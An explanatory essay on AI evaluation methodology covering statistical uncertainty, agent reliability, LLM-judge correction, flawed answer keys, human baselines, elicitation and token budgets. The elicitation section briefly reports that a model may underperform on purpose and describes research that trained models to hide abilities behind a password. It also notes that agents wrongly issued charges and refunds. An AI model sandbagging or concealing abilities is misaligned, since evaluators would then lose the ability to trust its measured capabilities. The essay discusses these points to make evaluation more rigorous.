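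Evaluators can also use the variance estimates to decide whether to add questions or repeat runs. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but the table questions varied more in how often models got them right. An evaluator with a little more money should therefore probably spend it on more questions for the table task and on repeated runs for the logic task.

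The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that can fail. In the 198-item example, the items fall into two separate groups, so a bell curve describes them badly. The simple version also gives each item the same difficulty for every AI model, which is wrong if one model saw the item in training. NIST claims the gain only for statistical models that are "well specified", and notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check this. Wang is more sceptical of estimating difficulty item by item, citing two studies in which item response theory worked poorly. When answers vary a lot between runs, a few answers provide little information about any single item. Miller's formula seems the safer default for a headline score with plenty of items, and a GLMM is most useful for explaining the score.

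Miller's approach breaks down with very few items, though. If an agent fails all five tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if five failures proved that it could never succeed. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends a Bayesian version of the mixed model for such cases. The evaluator states a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and then updates it with the results. If the prior treats every success rate as equally plausible, five failures leave a 95% probability that the true rate is below 39%.

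Someone who already expected a rate of around 10% might put that limit at 19%, so the choice of prior can matter as much as the data. Luettgau and colleagues respond that evaluators have to state the prior openly, which lets others criticise it. Their framework also estimates several levels at once, such as items within subjects, and uses results at one level to inform estimates at the others. This is reasonable when data are scarce. However, they also treat two AI models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is not reasonable. A test with ten items produces such a wide interval that it could easily contain the interval from a test with 1,000, and the two models would then be counted as equivalent because there was too little evidence to tell them apart.

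### Comparing two models

Buyers usually want to know which model is better, and to find out they should compare the models item by item. Suppose models A and B each answer the 198 items once. A gets 158 right and B gets 146, so A leads by 6.1 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

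But both models answered the same items, and they agreed on most of them. Say both were right on 140 and both wrong on 34, while only A was right on 18 and only B on 6. A *paired* comparison uses the difference on each item, so that items which are hard for both models no longer add noise:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to fail the same items. Here the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1.3 to 10.8 points, so the same data are now enough to conclude that A is probably better.

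Averaging over runs helps too. Wang calculated how big a gap between two typical models has to be on HumanEval's 164 programming problems before it is statistically significant. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the gap has to be about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty and averaging removes much of the rest. Outsiders can do a paired comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each item, not just a leaderboard of total scores.

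*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Evaluators can calculate it before they spend any money. Miller gives the number of items needed as:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' within-item variances, each divided by the number of runs. The z terms set the risk of error and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

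Detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 items, assuming plausible values and no variation between runs. In Miller's example, a test with 198 items and one noisy run of each can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Ten runs of each item reduce that minimum to about 8 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.6. A developer who tests a new model on 198 items and finds "no significant increase" in a dangerous capability may have used a test that couldn't detect one.

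### Reliability as a separate property

Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first always fails the same tenth of the tasks and passes the rest, while the second has an independent 90% chance of success on each run of any task. If both attempt the same randomly chosen task five times, the first succeeds every time in 90% of cases, but the second does so in only 59% (0.9⁵), and nobody can tell beforehand which of its attempts will fail.

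"Reliability" has an older meaning in psychological testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* defines it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between test takers. Adding items to a test can improve its reliability in this sense, whereas a better test measures an agent's reliability more accurately without changing it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions,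 changed the data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost | Outcomes often differed between runs; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most agents coped with failures and new formats; rewording still caused trouble for many |
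| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining them | Calibration improved; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the harm was | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than the ones it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its confidence can't help a user decide which results to check.

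The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers kept safety separate because an average would hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

Part of this slow progress may come from how the researchers defined consistency. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0, although users would prefer the improved agent. Estimating p from five runs also makes erratic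 agents look more consistent than they are. On a task with a true success rate of 50%, chance would raise the expected score from 0 to 0.2.

The evidence has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and most agents were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement. Models released since mid-2026 may also do better. But the finding that agents often get different results on the same task doesn't depend on the overall score, and it is the one that matters most to someone about to deploy an agent.

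Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs attention, even though a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

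### Should evaluators have to repeat their runs?

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the reliability study, argues that repeated runs should be a fundamental requirement. A single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time.

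The main argument against requiring repeated runs is cost. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) gives the time and expense of repeated experiments as one reason few benchmark studies quantify uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $200 per attempt, one run of 200 tasks would cost $40,000, and five runs would cost $200,000.

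Repeated runs also use money that could be spent on new items. With the variances from the 198-item example, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 1.3 points with one answer to each of 1,000 items, and 2.0 points with five answers to each of 200 items. Requiring every evaluator to repeat every item would therefore make some accuracy estimates less precise.

A more limited requirement would avoid most of this. An evaluator could run all 198 items once and then repeat a random 50 of them four more times, which takes 398 attempts instead of 990. That is enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the agent itself. Evaluators could reserve full repetition for agents that will act without anyone checking their work, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' view that reliability requirements should increase with autonomy.

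However, five runs are far too few to show that an agent can be trusted with a particular task. An agent with a true success rate of 55% has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, an evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row.

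## Graders, answer keys and human baselines

A standard error describes how much a score varies by chance, not whether the grader marked the answers correctly. The grader can be a program, a person or an LLM judge, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

A program works well for grading answers that it can test or compare with a key, such as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a piece of code. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same mark, but it may reject a right answer in an unexpected form. One problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is to find the tension in a rope that ties three balls together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P ÷ (3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer in the key is √6P ÷ 18, which is the same quantity, but the program gave the model zero because it compares how expressions are written. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026)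 report many such cases in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

Human graders are suited to work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a letter to a customer explains a rejected claim accurately and clearly. They are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give this work to an LLM judge with a rubric. In RAND's tests of LLM graders, using a single rubric cut grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases the judge matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

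Evaluators agree that they need to check automated graders against human judgement. The Network recommends comparing automated scores with human ones on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias, but it doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how closely the scores should agree.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose the insurance company has a model write 1,000 letters to customers, and an LLM judge passes 700 of them. Staff grade another 300 letters by the same model and find 200 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 190 of the good ones (95%) and 20 of the bad ones (20%). If θ is the true share of good letters, then:

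0.70 = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

θ = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67

The corrected score is therefore 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

The size and direction of the error depend on how good the model is. This judge scores a model too high if its true rate is below 80% and too low if it is above 80%. A model with 40% good letters would score 50%, and one with 95% would score 91%, so the gap between them would shrink from 55 points to 41.

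The correction needs a reasonably good judge. If the judge passed 60% of good letters and 50% of bad ones, the formula would divide by 0.10, and a one-point error in the pass rate would become a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected scores can also become unstable when people have graded only a few answers. Its diagnostics could show that a comparison was unreliable, but they couldn't fully fix it if the judge was poor.

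*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general form of the same idea. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge on the answers that both graded:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade)

On the 300 shared letters, staff passed 200 and the judge passed 210, a difference of −3.3 percentage points. The estimate is 70 − 3.3, or about 67%. The method also works for scores that aren't pass or fail, such as marks out of ten.

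The table compares the methods on these letters. The last column shows what happens if the insurer reuses the same 300 human grades for a second model. Only 40% of that model's letters are good, but the judge passes 50% of all its letters.

| Method | First model (truth: 67%) | 95% margin | Second model (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 70% | ±2.8 points | 50% |
| The 300 human grades alone | 67% | ±5.3 points | 67% |
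| Correction for error rates | 67% | ±5.8 points | 40% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67% | ±4.6 points | 47% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. Among the other methods, prediction-powered inference is the most precise for the first model. It fails on the second because it assumes that the judge's average error stays the same. The correction for error rates still works on the second model. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer that correction, since evaluators often collect human grades once and reuse them.

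However, their correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. For example, a judge from the same family as one of the models might pass 30% of that model's bad letters but only 20% of the other's. Two models that both write good letters 67% of the time would then score 73% and 70%, and grading more letters with the same judge wouldn't remove the gap. The safest precaution is to have people grade some answers from every model in the comparison.

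Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. They treated the users' votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same pairs. For each of six models, they used a random tenth of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to test the correction, and repeated this 100 times. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

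They also asked whether an evaluator with a fixed budget for human grading should spend it on checking a judge or use the human grades as the result. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to make checking the better choice. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time before their correction can beat human grades alone.

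### How many checks, and how much agreement

The number of human checks should depend on how precise the result needs to be. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones and 30% of answers overall. Getting an interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 human grades, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. With 20 good and 20 bad letters instead of 300 total, the insurer's margin would be about 12 points either way. That might be enough to reject a terrible model but not to choose between two decent ones.

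*Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between graders: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but can handle more than two graders, missing grades and various scales. *Measurement Without Validity* also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance.

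A fixed minimum for alpha can disqualify a judge even though its error rates haven't changed. The insurer's judge agrees with staff on 270 of the 300 letters, which gives an alpha of about 0.77. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a model whose letters were 95% good, its agreement with staff would rise from 90% to 94%, but alpha would fall to about 0.55 because chance agreement would be much higher. The judge would then no longer be acceptable for safety scoring. Evaluators should therefore publish the two error rates beside any measure of agreement. Readers also need these rates to correct the score.

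Agreement also depends on the question. *Measurement Without Validity* compares classifications of the 55 papers made independently by its author and three language models from different families. They agreed well on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected measure (alpha was 0.83). But when they judged whether the measure suited the study, their estimates of the share of papers where it was missing, incomplete or unsuitable ranged from 61% to 84%.

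Even perfect agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, since three judges that all favour long letters will agree. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows from how umpires adjudicate military wargames, recommends using a panel of judges and reporting their disagreements instead of averaging their scores. It also recommends that judges record a reason for each verdict, so that people can check a sample, and that evaluators report how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge.

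### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders either agree or have a rule for settling disputes, but some disputes are hard to settle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists graded AI responses about mental health without knowing which model had written them. They disagreed even after spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together. Interviews suggested that they had understood the instructions but worked from different professional frameworks. Three people are a very small sample, but if this explanation is right, more training would not have produced a single correct grade.

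A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. An answer accepted by all ten experts and one accepted by only six both count as "correct", and a judge loses as much for rejecting the second as for rejecting the first. Evaluators can keep the whole spread of grades, but measuring it requires more raters. Turner reports in *New Google Framework Challenges AI Benchmarking Norms* that Google researchers simulated thousands of ways to divide a grading budget, using data on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of conversations. They found that evaluators often needed more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. A total of about 1,000 ratings could still be enough if evaluators divided them well. Grading more items helped them match the majority, while using more raters per item helped them capture the range of opinion.

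*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied seven datasets and found that spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 ratings per item could make model comparisons more reproducible. These estimates may be too low, because a strict rater tends to be strict on every item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

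Checking a sum doesn't require 100 raters, though. If the insurer's staff disagree about whether a letter states the policy correctly, a lawyer can probably settle it. If they disagree about whether the letter is sympathetic enough, the insurer should report the split, because customers will probably disagree too.

### Wrong answer keys

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, or write one into a key that nobody else checks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. The problems asked for numerical answers that a model could not easily guess, to avoid relying on an LLM judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and code, at first seemed to fail several problems. When the researchers consulted the experts who had written those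 problems, most of the apparent failures turned out to be subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, the model had 49 of the 50 right.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks and attributed 194 to a flawed question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, the model's score rose from 61% to 87% after experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one.

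The rise on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, from 47% to 79%, is harder to interpret because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores cover different sets. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. But Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often had a correct solution where the key was wrong, so the removed questions were not all questions it couldn't answer.

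Both groups also looked for errors mainly where the model appeared to have failed. For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Such an audit can raise a score but will rarely lower it, because nobody looks for cases where the model and the key share a mistake. These cases should be rare in TheoPhysEval, where a wrong number is unlikely to match the key by chance. However, some of its experts used AI tools to solve their problems, and a model could repeat an error introduced by one of these tools. Auditors could also check a random sample of answers marked right, and show experts the two conflicting answers without saying which is the key.

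Errors in an answer key matter most when models are more accurate than the people who wrote the key. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A weaker model that misses one of the other 95 questions but gives the key's wrong answer on two of the five scores 96% and ranks higher. Small gaps between models near the top of a benchmark may therefore reflect errors in the key more than differences in ability.

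People can still grade such models if checking an answer is easier than finding it. The TheoPhysEval experts made mistakes in their solutions but recognised them once a conflicting answer prompted them to look. Checking will get harder as the problems do. Benchmark makers can choose questions whose answers are easy to verify, as Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors to do, and in mathematics a program can check a formal proof line by line. Accepting an answer because several models agree on it is a poor substitute for checking, as *Thumb on the scale* warns, because the models may all have learned the same mistake.

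### Human baselines

A *human baseline* is the score that people get on the same test, and any statement that a model is "better than humans" depends on it. A baseline could come from trainees with two minutes per claim or from senior staff with an hour and the full file. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important differences between their test and the model's. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all three.

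Image question-answering benchmarks are no better documented. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Readers therefore can't tell whether the original studies were careful.

To find out how much these details matter, Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, most with two possible answers. Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read the question before some images and after others, which made four combinations. Online participants averaged 67% when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they had unlimited time and read the question first. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score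 and only six beat the second, so a company could truthfully report that most of these models outperform people or that most don't, depending on which score it used.

Even the easier conditions may have underestimated people. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, participants averaged 61% at best, only 11 points above what they would get by guessing, while the benchmark's paper reports 99% for humans. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen, and recommend either letting people zoom in or labelling the score as limited by the display. A model that scores 80% on V\* would be well above one human baseline and well below the other.

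Pay and preparation affect effort. People who earn a fixed fee per test benefit from finishing quickly, and one participant in a follow-up to the image study just clicked through. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI models choose and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their task and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That is a fair way to compare a model's judgement with a person's, but a company deciding whether to replace its researchers would need a different baseline, because its researchers can use AI for design and interpretation too.

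*TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its baseline, which is a harder standard than the average attempt. If each expert has a 30% chance of beating a model, the best of three will beat it 66% of the time. The same model would usually beat one expert but lose to the best of three, so anyone writing a headline about "human experts" should say which comparison they mean.

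## Elicitation: how hard to try to bring out a model's ability

A comparison between people and a model means little unless both have enough time and suitable tools. *Elicitation* is the work of adjusting prompts, tools, settings and computing budget until a model shows the level of ability the evaluation is meant to measure. The Network points out that this need not be the highest level possible. An insurer that wants to know how a chatbot will serve its customers should test it with the prompt and tools it will have in use, but a government checking whether a model could help someone attack a hospital should look for the best prompt anyone could write.

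Elicitation is supposed to bring out abilities that a model already has from training. The distinction is blurred because fine-tuning, one elicitation technique, is itself a short round of further training. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) suggested treating a failure as superficial if a small amount of training data would remove it and the fix would carry over to nearly all other tasks. By that test, training a model on a few hundred examples to stop it from garbling its commands counts as elicitation, but extensive training in organic chemistry doesn't.

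### Why a failure proves less than a success

The argument from a success has two premises:

1. The model completed the task under these conditions.
2. It did so by using the ability in question, not by luck or by finding the answer somewhere.
3. Therefore, the model can do the task under these conditions.

The argument from a failure needs a different second premise:

1. The model did not complete the task under these conditions.
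2. If the model could do the task, this much effort would have brought the ability out.
3. Therefore, the model can't do the task.

An evaluator can often check the premise about luck by reading the transcript and running the task again. The premise about effort is much harder to check because it concerns prompts and tools that nobody tried. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound, which outsiders with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that if an academic paper's capability claim leaves out the elicitation, the claim is only about the one configuration tested.

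A failure to elicit an ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the elicitation was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model can write a working attack on a certain program. A failure lowers that chance to 9% if their elicitation would reveal such an ability 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it would reveal it 30% of the time.

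### What could support a claim of inability

The causes of the failures are the best place to start. METR's guidelines sort them into three groups:

- *Spurious* failures have little to do with ability. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an answer that the model submits unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
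- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one task that could do harm on others. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but an instruction to hurry might cause mistakes elsewhere.

If 40 out of 50 failures are refusals and crashes, the evaluator has learned little about the model's ability. A claim of inability is much more plausible when the same technical misunderstanding causes all 50 and persists after several attempts to correct it. METR described its categories as informed guesses because it had not yet tested whether they behave as expected.

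Researchers can also test an elicitation technique on a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to reveal certain abilities only in response to a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. An evaluator who can only chat with a model therefore has weaker grounds for concluding that it lacks an ability than one who can fine-tune it. However, the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, and a technique that uncovers them may not work as well on abilities that nobody hid.

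Another check is to have a second team try to get better performance from the model. METR asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggested that another team later try to find one. Over time, these attempts would give evaluators a track record. If second teams had found large improvements in six out of 20 cases, evaluators should not assume that a first team's elicitation works 90% of the time.

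Outside evaluators often have to take some of the developer's claims on trust. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on information from OpenAI about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even a long series of failures would be poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Running an elicitation experiment

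*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that make the model plan or divide up the task, and give it tools such as a command line. They can generate several answers and choose the best, or build a scaffold that leads the model through repeated revisions. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would have.

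AISI's researchers first establish a baseline, so they can tell whether the elicitation achieved anything, and run a pilot. They also report the techniques that failed, which saves colleagues from trying them again. The Network similarly asks evaluators to record each change of prompt or setting, why they made it, and how the results changed, and to keep the settings they discarded as well as those they chose.

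The Network also recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators read the model's answers to a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five items by hand, to see whether it understands the instructions at all. They use a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, to compare prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20% to 30%, the evaluation set, for the final score, and don't look at it until they have finished tuning. (Splits and holdouts were among the practices that fell short of consensus in the Evals-Consensus survey.)

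Suppose the insurance company skips this step and tries 20 prompts on all 200 of its items. The model's true accuracy on these items is 74% with every prompt, but it answers 60 of them inconsistently, so a single run has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The highest of 20 such scores will, on average, be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy. The insurer would report roughly 77% and wrongly conclude that the winning prompt improved accuracy by three points. With only 50 similar items, the best score would average about 81%.

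The percentages are only a starting point because, as the Network acknowledges, the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share of the total. Three-quarters of the insurer's items would be 150, leaving about 50 for the final score. If the insurer had 5,000 items, it could still tune on 150 and report results on nearly all the others.

Keeping the final items untouched is difficult when a final run fails for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. METR's guidelines let evaluators correct such a spurious failure even at that stage, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. This can inflate the score, since people look for bugs in failed runs more than in successful ones. Erring toward a high score is arguably right when testing for dangerous abilities, where a developer may have reasons to want a low one. METR treats it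 as a warning sign if exclusions and repeated runs significantly lower the score. Repairing only the failures would be a bad rule for comparing products for sale, where evaluators should look for the same bugs in successful runs too.

### Repeated attempts

Some users can try many times and keep whatever works. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per attempt, that is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. An evaluator who made 10 attempts would see no successes about 60% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

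The formula applies to a single task, so evaluators can go wrong by applying it to an average. The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a model averages 5%. On the first, it has a 5% chance of success on every task. On the second, it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others.

| Attempts at each task | 5% chance on every task | 10% chance on half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
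| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 50% |

A model can have the same average success rate on two benchmarks after one attempt, but someone who can pay for 200 attempts could solve every task on the first and only half the tasks on the second. Evaluators therefore need results for each task to predict how much repeated attempts would help.

In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) quotes an early example in which AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost none of its problems on the first try, but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A programmer can run the code to find out which attempt worked. Without such a check, somebody has to choose among the answers, and Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR also quotes, found that common ways of choosing stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

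### What larger budgets reveal

Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can work. These limits used to have little effect on results, because older models soon got stuck. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models could benefit from much higher limits. AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models a selection of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per attempt and added a tool that condensed earlier work so that agents could keep going.

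Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so if going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds four percentage points, the next four points take another 20 million tokens and the four after that another 40 million. The average attempt at AISI still cost only about $10. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

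AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the newest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Tasks that take people ten times as long need about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

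The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the data. UK AISI says the longest task in its suite takes a person 12 hours. METR also quotes an earlier AISI remark that, without the cap of 2.5 million, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The suite provides good evidence that small budgets hide some of a model's ability, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much.

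Results in other subjects are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain compared with using the usual published budget, or the top of the published range where budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
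|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the starting budget was raised by only about a third. AISI reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of longer work not helping, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

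These scores are also generous because each attempt could include up to 999 submissions and, on the pass-or-fail benchmarks, counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts, the model also learned whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting again added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker can see whether an attempt worked, but someone with a hard chemistry question usually can't tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

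These gains may also be too large because McFadyen and colleagues measured performance at smaller budgets by checking how far each long attempt had got by the time it had used that much. METR notes that an agent might work differently if it were told from the start that its budget was smaller, much as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. The early part of a long attempt could then understate what a short one would achieve. METR considers the size of this effect unclear, and recommends telling agents both their budget and how the evaluator will score them.

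More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's earlier finding that elicitation made more difference than model version on certain agent tasks. But in February, METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither tool seemed to do better for measuring the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An evaluator with limited time might therefore do better to raise the budget of a decent scaffold than to build a complicated one.

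### The same prompt or the best prompt

Evaluators who compare models have to decide whether to treat them identically. Suppose the insurer tests two models with two prompts and gets these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 72% | 82% | 82% |

Model A beats model B by eight points with the first prompt and loses by 12 with the second. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B wins by two. Using one prompt for both favors whichever model it happens to suit, even though it seems fair. Using the best prompt for each avoids this, but the result then depends on how much effort went into finding those prompts. If A's developer spent a month on its prompt and B's spent an afternoon, the difference in scores partly reflects the developers' effort.

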